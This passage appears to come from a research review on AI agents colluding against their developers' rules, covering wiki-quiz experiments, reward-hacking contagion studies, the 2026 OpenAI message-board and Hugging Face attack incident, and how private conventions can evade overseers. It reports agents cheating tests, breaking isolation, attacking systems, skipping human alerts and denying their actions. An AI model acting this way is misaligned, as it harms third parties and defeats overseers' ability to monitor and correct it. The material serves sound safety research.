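With 128 copies, four of the five models colluded more than predicted. Three of them exceeded the prediction by 8 to 14 points. For the fourth, Qwen3-32B, the difference is within the margin of error, because its holders posted so rarely in pairs that there was little to measure.

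### How precedent enters

Studying pairs of copies mainly shows a model's default salience, meaning the titles and habits it starts with. In a large swarm, a copy also reads pages that dozens of other copies have written on, so what they did before can change what it does next.

Precedent made Gemma copies more likely to post the answers they held. Copies that had the first answer had not yet read anything, and they posted it 93% to 98% of the time at every swarm size. Copies that first held an answer in round 2 had already read a page in round 1, and they posted more often when that page had more notes.

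Tan and colleagues tested whether the page was the cause by planting a real page from a 64-copy game in games with only two copies. Among the copies that read the usual page before they first had an answer, 62.8% then posted, compared with 19.5% when nothing was planted and 67.3% in the 64-copy swarm. Planting only the page's answers raised the rate to 45.6%, while planting only the seekers' requests for help raised it to 29.6%.

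Gemma's copies posted 42.0% of the time after finding the answer they needed, and 65.0% of the time after finding the same notes about a state that wasn't in the current question. If they were returning a favour to the holders who had helped them, they should have posted more often when the notes had the answer they needed. Tan and colleagues conclude that the copies learned from the notes what was normal on the wiki. The wording also mattered, because only 12.8% posted when the page gave the answers as bare numbers.

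Other models reacted differently to the same kind of page. Answers to the first question reduced how often Qwen3-8B's holders posted, from 79.5% to 59.0%. The researchers also had several models rewrite the planted answers to test whether copies respond most to their own model's writing, and on average they did not. Gemma's wording had the strongest effect on Gemma and gpt-oss-120B, and among the strongest on Qwen3-8B. So the copies met because they chose the same titles, and there was no sign that they favoured their own model's writing.

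For Qwen3-8B, precedent affected whether seekers kept using the wiki. In pairs, 72 copies read a page with no note from the other copy in round 1, and 23 of them later stopped using the wiki and guessed. None of the 28 copies that had seen another copy's note did so. In larger swarms almost every copy finds a note, so the share of seekers that switched to guessing fell from 23% in pairs to 1% with 128 copies. Accounting for this raises the prediction for 128 copies from 75% to 86%, close to the measured 87%. But the researchers found this explanation after seeing the prediction's error, so the close fit is not an independent test.

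Qwen3-4B's seekers often guessed, but when several notes agreed on a number, other seekers preferred that number. Holders all post the same true answer while guesses vary, so the true answer stands out more when there are more holders. In a 16-copy swarm, planting one more correct note raised the use of the true answer from 54% to 75% among seekers who could already see it. Planting a wrong note instead lowered it to 38%.

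Precedent can therefore increase collusion in several ways, and it is hard to predict which one a new model will follow. Tan and colleagues wrote down their forecasts and criteria for success before 14 of their tests, and only 5 of those tests met every criterion. The finding that collusion rises with swarm size doesn't depend on these tests, but the explanations for how the largest swarms behave are less certain.

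### Telling the copies about each other

The standard prompt doesn't mention copies. In other runs, Tan and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent that a certain number of other instances of it were taking the quiz. In a stronger version, they told the agent that these were copies of it, with the same weights and instructions.

The stronger sentence had the most effect in small swarms. Compared with the milder sentence, it raised Gemma's collusion rate by 18 points with 4 copies and 11 with 8, but by less than 5 with 16 or more. The researchers had expected the most effect in large swarms, where there is more precedent to respond to. But with 64 copies, the milder sentence alone already gave a rate of 94%, which left little room for an increase.

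The number of copies stated in the prompt explains much of the difference. In swarms of four, the stronger sentence raised the posting rate of late holders (those that first held an answer in round 2) by 21 points when the prompt gave the true number, but by only about 5 points when it falsely said there were 64 copies. Under both sentences, Gemma's copies put 91% to 95% of their first notes on a single title, so learning about their copies affected whether they posted but not where. Ballestero and colleagues likewise found that telling models about their copies hardly improved matching.

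### How cheating spreads once others can see it

In the quiz, a seeker needs a holder's help to break the rule. A programmer can cheat on a test alone, so any effect of seeing others cheat comes from precedent or from learning the method. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied this case in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check.

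Each agent had to write a program, but one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to report the problem if the task was impossible. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input. Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna.

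Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, while 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it.

Among agents that saw in the record that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single accepted cheat raised the share of cheaters from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

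Rejecting the cheat helped only partly. When agents read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Vaid suggests that agents take acceptance as permission, but also that the record gives them working code, even when the cheat was rejected.

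Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After the same warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't label the cheat, compared with 82% when the record already showed it as accepted.

The number of agents made almost no difference by itself. With an empty record, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. But cheating spread in large groups when agents could see it. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each seeing the code of six neighbours, and planted one agent that always cheated. The submissions had no labels. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

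The habit didn't always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a separate experiment, where agents went on to a second problem within the same conversation, 70% of those that had been shown an accepted cheat on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had begun with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. Replacing agents between tasks may therefore remove much of the effect, as long as the new agents don't receive the old record.

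All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, but agents have also cheated in a less artificial setting. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes Gemini 3.1 Pro agents trying to prove mathematical conjectures. Whenever a proof passed the automatic grader, the system added it to a library that all the agents could study. This was a case study, so it can't show how many agents would have cheated without the library.

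Studies of simpler choices suggest that the influence of others doesn't weaken as groups grow. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports that the majority's influence on each agent stayed about the same or increased slightly as groups grew from 20 to 500 agents. Flint and colleagues found that larger groups in the naming game still developed stronger biases when agents also gave each other short reasons for their choices.

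Precedent also shaped behaviour on a real wiki. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, analysed edits that agents from OpenAI's test systems made to a small public wiki in May and June 2026. Unlike the wiki in the quiz, it listed recent edits. If a page accounted for a fifth of the latest 100 edits, an arriving agent had about a one in five chance of choosing to add to it. Agents also picked usernames and wording roughly in proportion to how often each appeared in what they could see.

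Whether a page attracted an agent depended mainly on whether it was visible at that moment. Among pages with similar numbers of past authors, one with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to attract an agent as one with a single recent edit. Among equally visible pages, having more than a few past authors made no further difference. The logs record what was displayed, not what each agent read, so they can't prove that agents copied what was on the page. If agents did copy it, whoever writes on such a wiki while it is quiet can set the convention for every agent that arrives next.

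## How did OpenAI's agents come to coordinate without permission in 2026?

The edits that De Marzo and colleagues analysed came from DSEwiki, a small German programming wiki that AI agents began using in May 2026 to share answers to a timed test. In July, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another set up a message board inside the company's own systems. Hundreds of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

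Neither incident was an experiment, so there is no comparison group with which to establish causes. In both cases, the agents had to find one another, form conventions and choose to help, but some of these steps are better documented than others.

### The wiki in May and June

Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026) made the wiki case public in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, which reports about 18,000 posts. The agents were taking a test of five or six rounds. In each round, they had to give a number from a public statistics website, and each question was a variation on the previous one. Many runs received the same task at about the same time but progressed at different speeds, so an agent on the fourth question could post its earlier questions and answers for an agent still on the second. Tan and colleagues modelled their quiz on this situation.

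The test environment was supposed to stop agents from writing to the internet. Von Arx and colleagues say the agents colluded, meaning that the agents cooperated to gain an advantage in a way their developers did not intend.

The evidence that these were OpenAI's agents is circumstantial but strong. According to TechSpot, it includes the names the agents chose, the servers their traffic came from and visits to the wiki from OpenAI-owned addresses. OpenAI disputed that the activity was hacking, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* records, and said it had not reviewed the report before publication. Researchers soon found traces of the agents on other sites. Fortune (2026) describes nearly 30 edits on a chemistry teacher's wiki and more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a question on cancer statistics in Iowa.

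### The message board in July

The July case is better documented because outsiders could read the agents' reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR and one for Redwood Research, both of which study risks from AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

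The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Some of its tasks are unintentionally impossible because the flaw cannot be exploited. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among them. So at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks were discussed.

The stuck agents also had a common goal. Their tasks differed, so one agent's answer was often no use to another, but a general way to get a passing score would have helped them all, and one agent's pass did not hurt the others' chances. They had a shared medium too, a store of software packages where they could see traces of each other's activity. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs, some lasting days. Even if very few agents would think of leaving a message, a group that large is likely to contain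 several that do. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more room to reason.

Agents coordinated even without impossible tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, points out that the wiki agents had been given ordinary, harmless web searches. Like the July agents, they had a place to write and many other runs that could use the same information.

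### How the agents found one another

Nobody has established how the first agents came to choose DSEwiki. Reuters reported that OpenAI had not publicly explained how or why its agents used outside sites as message boards. Copies that met the same obstacle may have independently tried the same site, or some may have learned of it from others elsewhere. The wiki's logs can't show which happened, because they record an agent's activity only from the time it arrives.

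Of the 1,201 agent names that De Marzo and colleagues studied most closely, 798 began by adding to an existing page of answers and 403 by opening a new one. In 89% of cases where agents added to a page they had not edited before, the page appeared in the latest 100 edits. An agent typically stayed for about two hours and remembered nothing afterwards, but the pages remained for later agents to use.

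In July, some agents began exchanging messages. About five hours later, another agent, unaware of them, started what became the main message board. It had decided that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same package store, and posted a short request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Wijk and colleagues quote one newcomer's reasoning: "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board".

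These agents probably did not get the idea from old messages. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the package store since May, but OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July and says that this erased all the notes. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were leaving messages again the next day. In the terms used for the quiz, this looks like default salience rather than precedent, since the agents had no old messages to copy. However, the research model may have learned some of this history in training, which OpenAI says it went through while the earlier board existed.

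### How conventions formed

Messages on the July board soon followed a pattern. Nearly all began with "zz", which put them at the top of the list, because the agents' usual tool showed entries in reverse alphabetical order. The messages then gave their type (such as ASK, ANSWER or OFFER), the names of the sender and recipient, and often a label to use in the reply. Many agents named themselves after their task, which let others with the same task recognise them.

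The origin of "zz" is uncertain. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agent that founded the board may have copied it from an unrelated entry whose name started with those letters. Mowshowitz traces it to the wiki, where an agent had given a page a name beginning with "ZZZ". But Von Arx and colleagues believe that the wiki agents were probably a separate group from those that attacked Hugging Face. If so, "zz" could have passed from one group to the other only through training or unrecorded contact.

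One agent created a personal mailbox on the board on 9 July and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list too crowded and created its own mailbox, apparently without knowing about the first. This one attracted replies. Several hours later, a third agent made one, and within minutes a fourth had inspected it and copied the format. The convention spread once agents could see it working, and by 13 July some 19,500 messages had used mailboxes.

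De Marzo and colleagues used 17 pairs of competing forms to measure how much agents on the wiki followed their own habits and how much they copied. For example, some agents called the fourth round "R4" and others called it "#4". An agent that saw only "#4" on a page still wrote "R4" 5% of the time. Agents went against the page more often, 14% of the time, on choices that models make in all their writing, such as whether to put "confirmed" in capitals. When one form was more common on the page and another was more common in the latest uses elsewhere on the wiki, agents followed the page in 72% of cases. Each page therefore became consistent, but pages differed from each other.

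Agents on the July board often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The investigators found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding material. The agents' way of writing was therefore close to a private convention in practice, although they had not encrypted these messages and anyone with access could read them.

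### Dividing the work

Ballestero and colleagues found that copies are bad at choosing different things, and the July agents noticed the problem. One agent, which later became a main coordinator, complained of "too many duplicate efforts". It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger reasoning budget, so the founder sent it a file of notes and left it to continue the work. The coordinator then gave hundreds of assignments to particular agents, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed parts of their work on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that came from this coordinator, directly or through others.

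Agents with identical tasks sometimes formed what they called "exact task teams". During the attack on Hugging Face, agents specialised in separate "lanes", and a few took charge of assigning the lanes.

The agents adopted rules about who owned what, and words such as HOLD, STOP and VETO, to manage shared files and tools. These conventions sometimes worked well. In one team, the owner of a shared file stopped responding, and a teammate hesitated to replace the file because only the owner was supposed to write to it. The teammate checked how long another agent had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and made no further changes.

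At other times the rules failed. One agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that someone had overwritten its work despite a HOLD, and could not tell whether whoever did it was careless or hostile. On 13 July an agent admitted it had accidentally posted under another agent's name. Some agents then began adding cryptographic signatures to prove who had written a message. At least 19 did so, in 429 messages, but one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

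This organisation does not show that the group was effective. By 13 July, the agents had still not found a general way to pass their impossible tasks. They had also spent days worrying about a scoring check that OpenAI was not running. They had read about it in the paper on ExploitGym, and hundreds of copies worked on the assumption that it applied. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, but say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

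### Why the agents helped

Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board when the attack began soon joined it. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to label why 100 of them joined, based on their reasoning during the hour when the most agents joined, and an agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
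| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to exploit | 25 |
| Helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour | 21 |

Most of these agents evidently hoped to gain something for their own task. But Wijk and colleagues also describe a general inclination to help "peers". Agents posted discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, and some passed on their notes as their runs were ending. Explicit trades were rare, and the investigators noticed no agents that tried to benefit from the others' work without contributing.

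Some agents even risked failing their own task so that the rest could learn something. Many of them believed that they had already disqualified themselves and had little to lose. One reasoned that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero". Others were reluctant but gave in after recruiters pressed them to keep a promise. Another agent proposed a kind of experiment that others then carried out, but cancelled its own version because the risk to its score seemed too high. The agents were inclined to help, but this competed with their interest in their own results.

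Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. A few refused to take part or limited what they did. One agent asked the message board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first complied. More often, agents noted the problem and carried on. One wrote that the task was impossible and added, "peers doing it. We should continue." Like the agents in Vaid's experiments, it treated what others were doing as a reason to do the same. A search of the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. Some reported their concerns to the board instead.

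The wiki's public record contains what the agents wrote but not their private reasoning, so their reasons for helping are much less clear. Agents posted answers too late to benefit from the posts themselves in that round, but they might have done so to help others, to get answers in return, or because everyone else on the page was doing it.

Wijk and colleagues studied only agents that had used the board, so their July findings don't show how strong the inclination to help was among the tens of thousands launched. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the incident. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. They did not check the labels in the table in detail. OpenAI had deactivated the research model, so they could not test how it would have behaved under other conditions. OpenAI also set the dates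 they could cover, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details, although the investigators say that, apart from removals they point out, it withheld nothing important to their conclusions.

### OpenAI's explanation and what it changed

One researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the agents' training had sometimes included collaboration with other agents, which could explain why they worked together. Testing that explanation was outside the scope of the investigation.

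OpenAI reports that it trains its leading models to communicate through a collaboration tool when it gives them one. It had also trained the research model specifically to persist and to work with other agents. When it reviewed past training, it found rare cases where agents without the tool had improvised ways to communicate. Often one agent had left a note to aid its memory or test a system, and another had found it and inferred that other agents were present. OpenAI believes that this behaviour began as a generalisation from training with the tool, and that later training reinforced it. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. That fits OpenAI's explanation, but the company reports no comparison with a model that never trained with the tool.

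OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on 25 July. It has since tightened the isolation of its test environments and begun to expand training on interactions between agents to make models harder to mislead through unverified channels. Instructions may also help. In preliminary tests, agents' tendency to break into systems outside their task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the system prompt and tools of OpenAI's public products.

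The company has also extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning to more of its training and testing. It says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But an alert alone would not have been enough. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents using the package store as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. Under the new rules, staff who receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

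## Does training for compatibility make collusion easier?

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes its agents began sending unauthorised messages by generalising from training to work in teams. That training gave agents a tool for talking to each other. Zero-shot methods teach agents to work together without such a tool, so they might seem even more likely to help agents collude. Before there were language-model agents, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) warned that greater skill at cooperation can harm people outside the cooperating group, and left open which improvements would do more harm than good.

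### The argument that it does

The argument has three steps:

1. Agents that can't talk to each other can collude only if their separate choices fit together.
2. Zero-shot methods make the choices of separately trained agents fit together.
3. Keeping agents from different training runs apart therefore protects an overseer less than it used to.

In games, at least, these methods clearly help independently produced agents coordinate. Other-play greatly raised the Hanabi scores of agents paired from separate training runs, and Chirra and colleagues found that programs written by rival companies' models work well together.

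Failures to coordinate also protect customers and overseers. The pricing programs of Eschenbaum and colleagues failed to keep prices high when they competed against programs from other training runs, and copies of two different models rarely chose the same wiki title. Zero-shot training is meant to prevent these failures.

But some collusion needs hardly any matching. A reviewer that approves everything works with any careless programmer, whatever conventions the programmer has learned. Agents with a private channel can agree on a plan. Skill at one task may also not transfer to another, since a network that learned Hanabi with other-play has learned nothing about naming wiki pages. The argument is more plausible for language models, since a model that has learned to look for the choice a stranger would make might do the same in a task where the overseer forbids cooperation.

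### The argument that it does not

Agents that want to avoid notice would benefit most from a private convention, and this is what other-play and off-belief learning try to prevent. The conventions that remain follow from the task, so an overseer who understands the task can work them out. The overseer is in much the same position as an unfamiliar partner, because neither of them was there during training. If the partner can tell what an agent will do, the overseer should be able to tell as well. (Agents that deliberately disguise a signal are a separate problem, because an overseer could look in the right place and still not recognise the message.)

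The training may also make little difference for copies of the same agent, because they are already compatible. Copies are the agents most likely to run side by side in large numbers.

This argument assumes that an overseer who can predict where two agents would exchange answers will check there. The overseer must also understand the task about as well as the agents do, which is easy in a game with ten levers but hard on a company's computer network.

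### Matching and being predicted

An invented example can test both arguments. Two agents work in separate sandboxes but share ten folders, and the overseer has forbidden them to exchange answers. One agent can leave an answer in one folder, and the other can open one folder. As in the lever game, a successful exchange is worth 1 in nine of the folders and 0.9 in the tenth, which is slow. The overseer can watch one folder.

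Two numbers matter. The match rate *m* is how often both agents pick the same folder. The prediction rate *q* is the share of those matches for which the overseer named the right folder in advance. The overseer therefore misses a share

m × (1 − q)

of all the attempts. The table compares an overseer who knows only the task and the training method with one who can also run the agents beforehand.

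| Pair of agents | Match | Predicted from the task | Missed | Predicted by running the agents | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play partners from one run | 100% | 11% | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| Self-play agents from separate runs | 11% | 11% | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| Other-play agents from separate runs | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Copies of one language model | 54% | 11% | 48% | 91% | 5% |

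Self-play partners always meet, but the folder could be any of the nine fast ones, so an outsider guesses it correctly one time in nine. Other-play agents always meet in the slow folder, which anyone who understands the method can predict. The language model has had no coordination training and is influenced by the folders' names. It picks "shared" 70% of the time, "temp" 20% and "misc" 10%, so two copies match in 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 54% of cases. An overseer who ignores the names has to guess among the nine fast folders, but one who has run the model can watch "shared" and catch 0.49/0.54 = 91% of the matches.

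For agents from separate runs, switching from self-play to other-play makes forbidden exchanges nine times as common. An overseer who relied only on isolation would face the full increase. An overseer who watched the right folder would miss none of the exchanges, compared with 10% under self-play. Which argument holds therefore depends on whether the overseer relies on isolation or on monitoring the right folder.

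There is a general reason why compatibility with strangers makes agents predictable. Suppose two agents choose independently, and each picks option k with probability pₖ. They match with probability Σₖ pₖ². An outsider who knows these probabilities and always names the likeliest option is right about either agent with probability max pₖ. Because the probabilities add up to 1,

Σₖ pₖ² ≤ max pₖ × Σₖ pₖ = max pₖ

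The outsider therefore predicts an agent's choice at least as often as the agents match. Self-play partners can exceed this limit because their choices are not independent, but depend on a shared chance outcome of training that the outsider hasn't seen. Agents can hide a convention from an overseer only if they share something the overseer lacks, such as a training history, a set of weights or old messages.

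### Copies match without the training

Tan and colleagues did not train their models to coordinate, yet copies of one model often chose the same title. An overseer could have caught most of these matches by watching one title per question. Gemma's most common form of title made up 76.4% of its choices, so two copies both chose it in 0.764² = 58% of cases, or about 91% of the 64% of cases in which they matched. For Qwen3-8B, the same calculation gives about 88%.

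An overseer can also forecast how much a group will collude. Tan and colleagues predicted the collusion rates of 22 mixed swarms before running them, and the forecasts held for 20. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash without the rule against sharing, they used the behaviour of pairs to predict that 32 copies would take 53.0% of their chances to collude, and the measured rate was 53.7%. With 64 copies, the measured rate was 62.5% rather than the predicted 54.2%, because seekers favoured answers on which several notes agreed.

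Such a forecast requires the right prompt. Removing the rule nearly doubled the chance that a Qwen3-8B seeker and a Qwen3-8B holder chose the same title, from 0.27 to 0.53. Another test used pairs of copies, each with four of eight answers, to forecast the rate for a swarm of 32 copies with one answer each. The forecast was 51%, but the measured rate was 61.7%, because copies with shorter notes chose different titles.

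### What each method adds

The methods for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners differ in which partners they add and in how much an outsider can predict.

| Method | Partners it adds | What an outsider can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | None | Little without running the agents |
| Symmetry removal | Other runs that use the method | That no code depends on arbitrary labels |
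| Fixed beliefs | Other runs with the same reference policy | Nearly everything, given that policy |
| Varied partners | Agents like those in the training pool | Little |
| Partner inference | Agents like those on its list | Little without the list and a record of play |
| Conventions formed during play | Most partners that also adapt | Little without a record of play |
| Shared written principles | Agents whose developers use the text | Much, for anyone who has the text |

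*Symmetry removal* makes conventions more public, but not completely, since codes such as the "play your fifth card" hint in Hanabi survive it.

Removing symmetries could also make copies worse at colluding, because copies match mainly through the labels that Hu and colleagues designed other-play to ignore. If all ten folders in the example were equally fast, an agent that respected every symmetry would choose each one 10% of the time, and two copies would match in 10% of cases instead of 54%. Other-play training would not guarantee this drop, however. When all the folders are equal, every policy scores 0.1 with a randomly relabelled partner, so unlearning an old preference for "shared" would not raise the agent's reward. Averaging the agent's choices over all the relabellings would remove the preference.

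*Fixed beliefs* make agents easiest for an overseer to understand. Two level-1 off-belief agents can't send a message whose meaning would be hidden from an overseer with the same view of the task, but they can still collude openly. In the cat-and-dog game, Alice would show Bob the animal even if an overseer had forbidden it, unless the reward also penalized her for breaking the rule. At higher levels, the overseer has to repeat each step of the agents' reasoning, which requires the reference policy and a lot of computation.

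The argument for concern best fits training with *varied partners*. An agent that has practised with many policies can follow many private conventions, depending on its partner. An overseer who tests it with one partner learns little about what it will do with another. If the training pool contains only near-identical partners, the method barely improves compatibility or openness.

*Partner inference* has a similar effect. However, if an agent keeps explicit probabilities for a list of partner types, and the log includes both the list and the current probabilities, the overseer can see which convention the agent expects. Without this record, the same action may look like a response to any of several types.

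*Conventions formed during play* work with the widest range of partners and are the hardest to predict from the task. The programs in Chirra and colleagues' study are unusually easy to inspect for agents of this kind. The researchers made each model keep a ledger recording the idea behind every revision, the test results and its reason for keeping or rejecting the change. An overseer could read the ledger and the code, but could not tell from either which signals a pair will end up using.

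*Shared written principles* best combine compatibility with openness. An overseer can read a text like that of Hayler and colleagues as easily as the agents can. The text is less useful if models interpret it differently, as some of the code agents seemed to. If agents or their developers keep the text from the overseer, it is no longer public, and a written list of page titles would be as private as any convention from self-play.

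### Ability and willingness

All these methods deal with whether agents *can* coordinate. Whether they *will* do so against a rule is a different question, and the wiki quiz allows a rough separation of the two. In a pair of copies,

collusion rate ≈ title match × posting rate × use rate

The title match mostly reflects ability, while posting and using answers against the rule reflect willingness. When the prompt included the rule, Gemma's holders posted 54% of their answers in pairs. If seekers use every answer they find, the formula gives 0.64 × 0.54 × 1 = 0.35, close to the measured 33.5%.

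If training made every pair choose the same title, Gemma's rate would rise from about 35% to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6's rate would stay at zero because it posted nothing under the rule. Without the rule, better matching could raise its rate a lot.

The calculation assumes that coordination training doesn't change how willing agents are to collude, but it might. An agent rewarded for helping partners may become more willing to help them when it shouldn't. It might equally learn to cooperate only when the task requires it.

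Studies of other games also suggest that the two don't always go together. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compares models from several developers and reports that Anthropic's frontier models mostly kept cooperating in the final round of a repeated game, when a purely self-interested player has no reason to and only 10% to 20% of people usually do. Their written reasoning mentioned fairness and mutual benefit. A test of how well a model understands a game would not reveal such a difference.

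### When agents are offered a secret advantage

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) studied willingness to collude more directly by offering agents the means and letting them refuse. It used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and claim that they match a target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, and losing a challenge brings a player closer to elimination. In Cleanup, players collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a shared river, and they can freeze a neighbour for five steps.

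The experimenters offered an agent one of two tools, either a private channel to one other player or a secret hint for both partners, such as advice never to challenge each other. In the standard offer, they told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted. Refusing carried no explicit penalty.

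Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always refused, but this changed when the experimenters described the same private tool in neutral words. The table gives acceptance rates for some of the models, first for the channel and then for the hint.

| Model | Described as unfair | Neutral wording | With ethical concerns raised |
|---|---|---|---|
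| Mistral-7B | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 81% / 83% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% / 98% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 16% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% / 0% | 58% / 90% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% / 0% | 100% / 49% | 0% / 0% |

The two models that had refused accepted harmless tools described in the same neutral wording at most 37% of the time, so they weren't simply accepting everything worded that way. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted a tool also depended on the wording. An overseer therefore can't infer from one refusal that a model would refuse the same tool if it were described differently. Some recent models also denied having accepted a tool when others could see only their public report.

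Removing the prompt's instruction to maximise survival and points changed how some models behaved. GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hint fell from 100% to 14%, although it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hint and 68% for the channel. The eight open-weight models behaved as before.

Agents that were willing to collude didn't always succeed. GPT-4.1 accepted every standard offer of the hint but chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of the offers led to a working alliance. Training that made GPT-4.1 better at predicting its partners might have helped it choose one that would accept, without making GPT-4.1 itself any more willing to collude.

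Zeng and Rudzicz then had four small open-weight models play with the tools. In Liar's Bar, allied players with the private channel challenged claims 30.7% of the time, down from 97.6% without it, and their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game. Of 1,869 private messages, 73.7% contained an agreement not to challenge and 79.6% revealed the sender's cards. In Cleanup, the excluded players' scores almost stopped rising once an alliance had a tool.

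These agents had no special training in coordination. They could negotiate through the channel or follow the instructions in the hint, and neither required the silent matching that zero-shot methods teach. Compatibility training should matter more where agents are willing to collude but have neither a channel nor a hint. The study can't show how much more, because it involved no further training of the models.

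### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have measured how much a model colludes before and after it is trained to coordinate with unfamiliar partners. Three studies from 2026 come close in different ways.

In *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) simulated the July incident with public models. Agents asked other agents for help much more often when they were told in the prompt that they had been trained to collaborate. The researchers call this prompting only a rudimentary approximation of such training.

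*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared seven families of models after pretraining, after learning from example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. The models played social dilemmas, games in which each player can gain by exploiting the others. In six of the seven families, models from both later stages cooperated less as they saw more past rounds, and they reacted more strongly to the longer history than the pretrained model did. But these stages don't specifically teach coordination, and cooperating in a social dilemma breaks no rule. The study does show that a single round would be a poor test, because the effect of training can depend on what agents have already seen.

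*PROVE* (2026) provides a better model for the measurement because it tests agents as both workers and reviewers, although its training is meant to prevent collusion. The agents take turns in the two roles, and a reviewer needs a log as evidence before accepting a peer's work. Training raised the share of defective work that reviewers rejected from 25.0% to 70.4%, with no detectable change in how well the agents did their own tasks. Before training, 30% accepted unsupported work after feedback had contradicted one rejection, and 83% did so after three. After training, the figure stayed at or below 5%.

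An experiment on coordination training could start from one model and train it in three ways, using the same harmless tasks and the same amount of training. The model would practise with agents from other training runs in the first condition, only with copies of itself in the second, and alone in the third. Each condition would need several training runs with different random seeds.

The agents would take a quiz like that of Tan and colleagues before and after training, with and without the rule against sharing. The experimenters would test copies, agents from separate runs and agents from different developers. They would record the title match, posting rate and use rate, and how often an overseer named the shared page in advance. One overseer would know only the task, and another could query the agents. The version that allows sharing would show whether training improved ordinary cooperation.

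The effect of practising with unfamiliar partners would then be

effect = (after − before, unfamiliar partners) − (after − before, alone)

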